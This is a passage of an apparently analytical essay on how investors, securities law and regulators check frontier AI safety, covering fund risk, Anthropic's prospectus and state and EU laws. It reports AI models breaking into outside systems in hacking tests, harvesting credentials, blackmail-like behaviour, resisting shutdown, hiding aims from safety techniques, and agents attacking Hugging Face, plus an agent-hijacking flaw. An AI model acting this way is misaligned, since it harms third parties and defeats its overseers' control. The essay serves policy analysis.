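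But the tools do give some attention to misuse and autonomy. Red-teaming can reveal dangerous capabilities, and Radical asks about sensitive or unintended uses that could hurt people. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* are largely about stopping criminals and hostile states from exploiting a company's technology. In ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, Fehlinger includes autonomy, oversight and safety among the subjects for due diligence.

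The emphasis also makes sense for most venture deals. A start-up that uses someone else's model to sort medical bills is more at risk from a privacy breach than from a model escaping its sandbox. But if a fund asks the same questions of a company that trains frontier models, the company could give good answers about bias, data and suppliers without saying anything about what its models can do to a computer network.

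### A fund with 30% in AI

An investor who cares only about money still has to estimate how much a safety failure could cost. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of a fund's assets are exposed to AI, and that each year there is a 2% chance of an incident that cuts the value of those holdings by 40%.

Loss if it happens: 30% × 40% = 12% of the fund

Expected loss: 2% × 12% = 0.24% of the fund each year

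An investment committee might ignore a loss of 0.24%, which is small compared with a venture fund's normal fluctuations, but it could hardly ignore a loss of 12%. If the chance of such an incident is 2% a year, the chance of at least one over ten years, a common lifetime for a venture fund, is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The fund could divide the 30% equally among ten developers, which would make a large loss much less likely if their accidents are unrelated. If each developer has a separate 2% chance of an accident that cuts only its own value by 40%, the expected loss is still 0.24%, but one accident costs the fund only 1.2%. The fund would lose 12% only if all ten had accidents in the same year.

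Some incidents would hit every developer, though. If one company's model were used in a deadly attack, governments might halt all frontier training, and customers might stop using any developer's agents. Developers also share contractors, as Anthropic and Meta did when both used Irregular for their hacking tests. If a single incident cuts the value of all ten holdings by 40%, the fund loses 12%, the same as it would with one developer.

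Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. For *n* equal holdings, the standard deviation of the fund's yearly loss (a measure of how far it typically strays from the average) is

*s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

where *s* is the figure for putting everything in one developer and *ρ* is the correlation between developers' losses. Here *s* is about 1.7%. With ten unrelated developers, the result falls to about 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.5 it falls only to about 1.25%, and a hundred developers would bring it down only to 1.19%. To reduce the shared part, the fund has to own less AI or help to make accidents less likely across the industry. A limited partner can be exposed in the same way without realising it, if the five funds it chose for variety all own shares in the same two developers.

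### Whether failing to ask breaches a duty

Angelo Calvello, a consultant and trustee of a police pension fund, argued in a 2026 column for Institutional Investor that investors who ignore frontier safety may be breaching their fiduciary duty, their legal duty to look after other people's money. In his view, the duty of care covers risks a prudent investor should have known to ask about, as well as those a company discloses. He thinks the summer's break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere made this risk foreseeable, and that the money at stake makes it material. Hardly any investors ask about it, though they routinely demand audited accounts from borrowers and evidence of security controls from suppliers.

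Calvello wants limited partners to ask private equity firms which outsiders can verify a company's controls, how quickly the fund would learn that one had failed, and what the fund would owe if the company's AI harmed a third party. Calvello also wants them to ask whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a deployment. Investors can ask these questions without judging how likely a catastrophe is, which strengthens the argument.

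The legal claim is weaker against venture firms than against pension trustees. Most venture funds are registered in Delaware, where a general partner's default duty of care prohibits gross negligence and worse, but not ordinary carelessness. Aran and Packin explain that the partnership agreement can weaken or remove even this duty, and that courts usually enforce such terms because limited partners are sophisticated investors. Limited partners also rarely sue. But an agreement between a pension fund and a venture firm doesn't release the pension fund's trustees from their duties to the pensioners.

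Calvello cites no court that has found such a breach, and a trustee could argue that hardly any prudent investor asks these questions yet. The 1932 tugboat case suggests that common practice is not always a defence, although it concerned negligence at sea. A trustee who asked the questions and recorded the answers would be in a much better position than one who never asked, even if the investment went badly. A limited partner that wants an enforceable duty can also negotiate one, such as a written promise that the general partner will read a developer's incident log before investing. If the general partner broke that promise, the limited partner might be able to sue for breach of contract. Venture firms rarely commit to specific checks like this.

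Investors may struggle to understand the answers. Only 19% of the large limited partners in the ImpactAlpha interviews thought they had enough expertise on data and AI, and even METR was unsure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment. But an investor with a competent adviser can find out whether a monitor was running or who may stop a test. The cost is reasonable for a large fund. In the example above, a $1 billion fund has an expected loss of $2.4 million a year, so questions that prevented a quarter of that loss would be worth $600,000 a year. For a $50 million fund they would be worth $30,000, which would not pay for a specialist, so small funds would probably have to share one. There is also demand for common questions. Project Liberty Institute's *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* reports that 88% of limited partners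 in an earlier survey wanted evidence-based questions on data and AI to put to venture funds.

Access is a harder problem. About 6% of venture investments typically produce 60% or more of the returns, so missing one great company can cost a fund more than backing several bad ones. When many investors want to join a round, founders can choose the ones who ask the least. Each investor is then tempted to rely on the others' checks, which Aran and Packin call "proxy due diligence". Their example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Sequoia Capital invested $214 million without uncovering the exchange's improper ties to a trading firm with the same founder. Tiger Global had even hired the consultants Bain & Co. before investing $38 million.

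An investor that is alone in asking hard questions about safety may lose its place in the deal. If every major investor asked the same questions, founders would gain nothing by going to a different one, which is a good argument for the voluntary industry code that Aran and Packin suggest. Limited partners could push for it by asking every venture firm that wants their money whether it follows the code.

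The hardest objection for Calvello to answer is that much of the harm would fall on people other than the fund's investors. A fund's loss, like a developer's, is capped no matter how much an accident harms the public. A venture firm with many investments can therefore skip safety checks and still serve its limited partners well, while customers and employees take its investment as a sign that somebody has checked. Fiduciary duty is owed to the people whose money is at stake, so it cannot fully correct this. It works somewhat better for a large pension fund invested across the whole economy, because wider damage would also reduce the value of its other holdings. If the incident in the example also took 5% off the other 70% of the fund's assets, the fund's total loss would rise from 12% to 15.5%.

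### Investors who said no

Very few public cases show an investor refusing, delaying or attaching conditions to an investment because of AI safety. In the clearest case, Hemmadi reports that Radical declined to invest in certain start-ups over AI safety risks. Hemmadi does not name the companies or describe the risks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the refusals were sensible or changed anything.

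Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, also raised concerns about one of Anthropic's models before the Trump administration's crackdown, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Raising concerns is a much weaker step than withholding money, and Amazon may have raised them as Anthropic's main cloud provider rather than as an investor. Amazon had a lot to lose from a serious delay. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, it booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding, as Fortune (2026) reported.

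The best-known use of investor pressure at a frontier developer was to reinstate a chief executive, not to examine safety. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. The board had not accused him of a particular safety failure, but the episode showed that investors without a formal vote could still influence who ran the company.

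Investors may turn down more companies than the public record shows. An investor that refuses a deal has little reason to announce it, since other founders might then avoid the firm, and confidentiality agreements often prevent it from explaining why. Morris and Rosenberg hoped that investors who used Radical's framework would share redacted cases. If those cases included refusals, other investors could learn which answers had ended a deal without anyone naming the company.

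## What a share prospectus must disclose and who checks it

A venture firm can refuse to invest until a developer lets it inspect internal files, but people who buy shares in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, usually can't negotiate anything. The law instead gives them a prospectus and a right to sue if it is wrong. The prospectus describes the business, the accounts, the managers and the material factors that make the shares risky. It is the main part of the registration statement that the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.

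A false safety claim in a prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars, while the same claim in a blog post may only embarrass it. SEC staff read the filing and can ask for changes, but they don't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Most of the checking falls to the company's directors and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), who have a strong reason to do it because buyers can sue them as well as the company.

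### Section 11

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies if a registration statement, on the day it takes effect, contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. For uncertain events, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, so even a remote disaster can be material. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Anthropic thought its IPO could value it at $2 trillion. At that value, a 1% chance of an incident that halves the share price is an expected loss of $10 billion.

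Buyers can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, every director, every underwriter, and any expert who agreed to be named as having certified part of it. They don't have to show that anyone lied or, in most cases, that they read the document. They can claim the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are now worth. If Anthropic's shares, sold at $83, fell to $50 when a false statement came to light, the claim would be $33 a share, or about $32 billion for the 980 million shares in the offering. The defendants could reduce this by proving that something else, such as a market crash, caused part of the fall.

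A company sued over a statement in its prospectus has few defences. It can argue that the statement was true or immaterial, that the buyer knew it was false, that the loss had another cause, or that the suit came too late, but it cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. The rule is strict because the company knows its own business best and is asking the public for money.

Section 11 is limited, though. Buyers must show that their shares came from the offering, which becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling theirs, and they must sue within three years of the offering. A developer also does not breach Section 11 if it tells the truth at the time of the sale but becomes careless a year later.

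### The reasonable investigation

Directors and underwriters, unlike the company, escape liability if they prove that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. The test is the care of "a prudent man in the management of his own property", a standard similar to that of the careful householder in Roman law.

In 1968 a New York court rejected the defence of the underwriters of an offering by BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, because they had accepted the managers' answers to their questions without checking them against the company's contracts and minutes. The court also held liable a director who had joined the board just before the offering and had taken his colleagues' word for most of the prospectus.

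Suppose a developer's prospectus states that the company monitors all its internal coding agents, but 20 of the 1,000 agents run without a monitor and nobody at the company has noticed. If a court finds the error material, the company is liable even though the mistake was honest. A director who only asked the chief executive whether the statement was true is probably liable too. An underwriter who had engineers check 100 agents drawn at random from the company's servers would most likely have found the gap. If the sample included none of the 20, the underwriter would have a good defence, because its check could have revealed the problem.

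Directors and underwriters have a lighter duty to check statements that rest on an expert's authority. They don't have to investigate audited accounts themselves, as long as they have no reasonable ground to doubt them. Banks had sold about $17 billion of bonds for WorldCom, a telephone company that collapsed in 2002 after hiding billions of dollars of ordinary costs. In the litigation that followed, the banks pointed out that auditors had approved the accounts. Judge Denise Cote ruled in 2004 that a bank may not rely blindly on an audit when there are "red flags", meaning signs that would lead a prudent person to question the figures. One possible red flag was that WorldCom reported spending a noticeably smaller share of its revenue on network lines than its main competitors did. She left it to a jury to decide whether this should have prompted questions, but the banks settled first, for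 about $6 billion.

### No auditor for safety

Safety claims in a prospectus have no equivalent of audited accounts. In principle, a developer could create one by quoting an outside evaluator's conclusion in the registration statement and naming the evaluator, with its written consent, as an expert. The evaluator would then be liable to share buyers for that part of the statement. That liability is a lot to ask of a non-profit such as METR, which takes no fee and has no agreed standards it could cite to defend its methods.

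Statements about safety therefore get the stricter test, which requires each director and underwriter to investigate. Under this test, banks should examine safety statements more closely than the accounts. They probably do the opposite, because they have decades of experience with accounts and very little with alignment tests, and a court can only demand what was reasonable at the time.

Red flags appeared before Anthropic's offering. METR published its criticism of the company's risk report six days before the filing. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in September with a warning about the company's direction, and the investor David Sacks said the offering "must be paused" until somebody investigated the researcher's claims, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Sacks had long accused Anthropic of exploiting safety fears for political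 advantage, so he was hardly neutral. A prudent bank would still have interviewed the researcher and asked for the examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report. Banks keep this work confidential, so outsiders will probably learn what the underwriters asked only if somebody sues.

SOC Investment Group, a shareholder advocacy group, asked the underwriter Morgan Stanley to postpone the offering, and on 10 November it urged caution again. If a letter like this names a specific problem, a bank that ignores it will find it harder to argue later that it had no reason to ask about that problem.

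### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in this section, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's filing. SEC rules require a short summary whenever the section exceeds 15 pages, which suggests that 93 is unusual. Many of those pages cover ordinary business risks, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

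The safety disclosures mix past events with possible ones. The table separates them, using Mills, Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

| Subject | Disclosed as fact | Described as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Four models entered real outside systems during hacking tests | Autonomous systems do harm at scale with no human involved |
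| Resistance to control | Models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown | Misaligned models used inside the company damage its research or the training of their successors |
| Measuring alignment | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims | The company becomes less able to measure how aligned its models are |
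| Safeguards against misuse | People have got round them | People do so again, or the safeguards fail in other ways |
| Weapons | The most capable models have shown abilities that could give real help to someone developing dangerous weapons | Misuse in biology causes greater harm than the cyberattacks seen so far |
| Insurance | | A catastrophe exceeds what any insurer, or perhaps the whole industry, can cover |

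The disclosure about hacking tests is fairly specific. It describes an incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information.

The warning about measurement may be the most important one for judging later claims. If a company expects to get worse at detecting misalignment, a test that finds none in 2028 will be weaker evidence than the same result in 2026. Anthropic's internal use of its models, which it also warned about, makes this problem worse. It told investors that its models do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could distort the evidence behind the company's other safety statements.

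If the insurance ran out, the victims would bear whatever Anthropic itself could not pay.

Critics still thought the document understated AI's risks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The key sentence does begin "Concerns have been raised". It attributes the concerns to people inside and outside the company but doesn't state how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. His description is fair, but his complaint is mostly about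 securities law, which protects buyers of shares. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone else.

### Why courts separate past from possible

A warning that something may happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. Shareholders sued Facebook over an annual report that warned that misuse of its users' data could cause harm. They alleged that the company already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year without deciding the question. Another appeals court has been more lenient, reasoning that readers understand risk warnings to be about the future. Since courts disagree, a careful company discloses when a risk it warns about has already occurred.

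Anthropic's lawyers evidently had this in mind. The filing states that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". If it had said only that models might reach outside systems, a buyer could have cited the break-ins that Anthropic had already reported on its website as evidence that the filing was misleading.

An accurate account of an event can still mislead by omission. According to Mills, the company told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In September, however, it had concluded that the models showed misalignment, including recklessness in pursuit of the task. Both statements can be true, because a model can act recklessly while pursuing only its assigned task. But a buyer who learned only the first would view the models more favorably than the company's own researchers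 did.

The Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a company's honest opinion is not false just because it turns out wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that states "we believe our models are safe" similarly implies that it has done serious testing and that the results did not mostly suggest the models were unsafe.

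### The comptroller's letter

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, oversees pension funds that held $330 billion at the end of August and serve more than 750,000 people. In October he wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to pause the offering until Anthropic fully and transparently answered the concerns about safety, governance and development that the company itself had raised, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, which relays an interview with CNBC. 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026) reports that he also warned that a catastrophic incident after the listing could sharply lower the share price.

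Levine had little leverage because the city's exposure to Anthropic was under $10 million, or about 0.003% of the pension money. But a fund that follows a broad share index has to buy a company's shares once the index includes it, so the exposure could become much larger without anyone deciding to invest. It therefore made sense to ask before the listing. His request, however, did not say how full an answer had to be, so Anthropic could not have known what would satisfy him.

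Anthropic opened talks with Levine, according to La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026), but did not pause. It had announced METR's new access on 15 October, but this fulfilled a September promise and was not a concession to him. After the filing came out, Levine renewed his warning and also complained about weak shareholder rights, according to البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026).

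A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of its board. A single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, so they can outvote all the public shareholders combined. A pension fund that grew worried about safety after the listing could complain, sell its shares or sue, but it could not replace the management.

Anthropic could probably have afforded a delay. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year, although its computing commitments were several times larger than that.

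### The sale of 19 November

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. According to DMNews, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offering price. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei after the filing, arguing that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became tied to public markets.

The sale shows that a long list of alarming warnings does not stop investors from buying, but not that they examined the warnings and found the risks manageable. If every buyer believed there was a 5% chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless, a fair price would be about 5%, or $4, lower. The price moved by more than $14 between the first day's opening and its close, so those figures can't show whether buyers applied a discount for safety.

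The worst risks may not affect the share price. If a catastrophe would ruin every investment, a buyer has no financial reason to choose a different share, so even a well-informed investor might ignore the risk. The share price is therefore a particularly poor measure of the danger Anthropic describes as existential.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, went public earlier in 2026. By Ortutay's count, risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus. That is at most 15%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. Part of the difference is reasonable because SpaceX also has to explain rockets and satellites, but that leaves even less room for AI.

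Gizmodo reports that SpaceX warned in its filing that Grok's ability to create "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might damage its reputation or drive away users and advertisers. By then Grok had produced an enormous number of such images, and regulators in several countries had acted. A warning about possible harm to the business is a weak disclosure unless the filing also describes what has already happened.

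Large investors objected to SpaceX before its offering, but their complaint was about control. In May, Levine and the heads of two other big public pension systems wrote that the reported plans would be the most favourable to management ever brought to American markets at that scale, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). Anthropic may have drawn questions about safety partly because it had written so much about the subject, which would give other developers a reason to write less.

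### Do the warnings bind the company?

One objection to this disclosure is that it mainly protects the company. A buyer who knew the truth cannot recover damages under Section 11, so Anthropic can no longer be sued for hiding a danger it has described accurately. The filing also does not commit Anthropic to reducing any of those dangers, and a developer could comply fully by disclosing that it does not test its models for dangerous capabilities at all.

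The usual reply is that a company is also liable for what it leaves out. A vague warning doesn't excuse leaving out a specific event the company knows about, so a developer about to list has to search its own records for incidents and decide which to disclose. The search itself is useful, since several developers learned of break-ins by their models only when they went back and looked. Warnings can also help people who own no shares, because someone harmed by a model could cite the prospectus to show that the developer foresaw the danger. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors its statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation".

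The reply works for honesty but not for safety, because Section 11 can make a developer admit that its monitoring is weak, but investors decide whether that matters. Promises made outside the prospectus are even harder to enforce. At the opening bell, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators regardless of what others do, but will pace itself only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors who sued over the speech would have to use the general anti-fraud rules and prove intent or extreme recklessness, and a court might well dismiss the promise as too vague to rely on.

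### Suing the company and its directors

Anthropic and SpaceX listed too recently for any court to have decided a Section 11 claim about their safety statements. The nearest precedents involve other products, such as Tesla's driver-assistance software. Shareholders sued over claims about the software's safety, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, partly because many of the statements concerned future plans. A statute protects such forecasts when they come with proper warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings, so a developer's forecasts have less protection in its first prospectus. Judges may still excuse a forecast that came with specific cautions.

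Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting a central risk to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Poor judgement is not enough, and most of these suits fail. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two crashes killed 346 people. It was settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company, not to the victims' families.

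Anthropic's directors could hardly deny that safety is a central risk after approving 93 pages of warnings. They would be most exposed to a shareholder lawsuit if they received a serious report and did nothing, and the harm it described then occurred. Good minutes, including a record of why they disagreed with a warning, would protect them. SpaceX's directors face less risk because the company moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies block such suits by anyone holding less than 3% of the shares.

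Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Once the company is listed, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of its shares can sue under Delaware law to enforce that duty, though an informed and disinterested board has wide discretion over the balance. People affected by the company's conduct cannot sue to enforce the duty unless they also own enough shares.

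## What regulators require and can verify

Securities law punishes a developer for misleading investors about its risks, but doesn't require it to reduce them. The new laws on frontier AI require developers to manage the worst risks, but mostly let them decide how. In the United States these are state laws, because Congress has not passed one.

Legislators have three basic options, which are to make a developer publish a safety framework and keep to it, to require an outside audit, or to forbid the release of a model until an authority approves it. California and New York rely on publication, and Illinois adds an audit. The European Union falls between audit and approval, because its regulator can inspect a model and have it taken off the market, but a developer doesn't need permission to release it.

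### The three state laws

The state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must manage any foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk counts only if the incident involves a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

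This definition leaves out many past failures. It doesn't cover the GPT-4o update that flattered users or the Grok feature that edited photographs to undress women, though both affected a great many people.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer must publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary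 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The developer chooses the tests and the limits. The California State Assembly noted in an analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required extensive testing before launch and a way to shut models down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

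SB 53 gives no official the power to enter a developer's offices, examine a model or run a test. The state can check whether a document exists and covers the required subjects, but it depends largely on insiders to find out whether the document is true. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

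New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill the legislature first passed imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amended law closely follows California's. The final penalties are about a tenth of those in the original bill, which allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*.

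The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California's law in some ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, it must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, so it is not a licence that the office could refuse because a model is dangerous. The office's powers to write rules and consider additional reporting requirements are more useful.

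Illinois has the only audit requirement of the three. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers don't need a framework until 1 January 2028. From then on, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, which include following their own framework.

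Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

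State officials can ask for the report too, but the law gives them only a redacted version, so the auditor, a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, will see more than the government does. The law is a move from transparency towards independent verification, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it. But the audit tests whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it exactly.

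### The European rules

The AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

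The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories write a framework and must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each new model, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on the tests, the safeguards and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators should normally take part.

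A signatory still writes its own definition of acceptable risk but, unlike in California, the regulator can check what the developer reports. The Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through its API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

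| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
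| Who can look behind the documents | No inspection power in the act | No inspection power in the act | A private auditor | The Commission, including by testing the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

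For a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is €600 million. The American maximums are small enough that such a company could treat a single fine as a cost of doing business, although the bad publicity might hurt it more. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how strictly it will use that power.

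### What Congress is considering

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of approval before release, since a developer would need that approval to launch an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws and contains no binding federal safety standards, but it would let the federal government block a model, a power California lacks.

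The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which resembles a permanent audit by public officials. It would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the draft immediately, developers would probably release several more generations of models first.

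The White House has favoured a lighter approach. In late 2025 it issued an executive order against state AI laws, relying mainly on lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, by October 2026, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override it, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

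### Testing by government bodies

Governments test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

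The access can go well beyond what a customer gets. For tests of its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models without some of the protections, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. That year, CAISI also found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could succeed about half the time in taking control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

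Government testers can also examine dangers that private evaluators cannot, such as models helping with nuclear weapons, where much of the evidence is classified. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to assess its models.

But the arrangement is voluntary, and the developer decides which version to hand over, when and for how long. Neither body has legal authority of its own to block a release, so a developer can launch regardless of what the testers find. The testers have some influence, since few companies would want to explain later why they ignored a government warning, but that influence is weaker if the warning stays confidential.

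Government testers need to contain their tests as carefully as the companies do, because models also acted against outside parties during the British institute's tests.

### Applying the deadlines to the Hugging Face attack

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the reporting rules because OpenAI later published a detailed timeline. California's law was in force at the time but New York's was not, so the New York dates below show when reports would have been due if the act had applied.

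Both laws can cover an unreleased model, because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and do not require that it has been released. They also require the state's reporting form to cover whether an incident involved internal use. The research model behind most of the attack would therefore count if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model to others, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for a model it kept internal.

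California's clock starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred, or earlier, when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief. The deadlines depend heavily on which event counts:

| What OpenAI learned | Date | Report due in California | Report due in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its agents were scanning the internal network and exchanging messages | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
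| Someone had taken control of the package store | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| A security tool had flagged more unusual activity involving the store | 19 July | 3 August | 22 July |
| Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

On the most natural reading, OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, when its staff linked the agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its responsibility the next day, well inside both limits, although a public announcement is not a report to the state.

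If the June alert had been legally reportable, New York's reporting deadline would have fallen 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's on the attack's second day. The shorter deadline could therefore have given an official the chance to ask why the test was still running.

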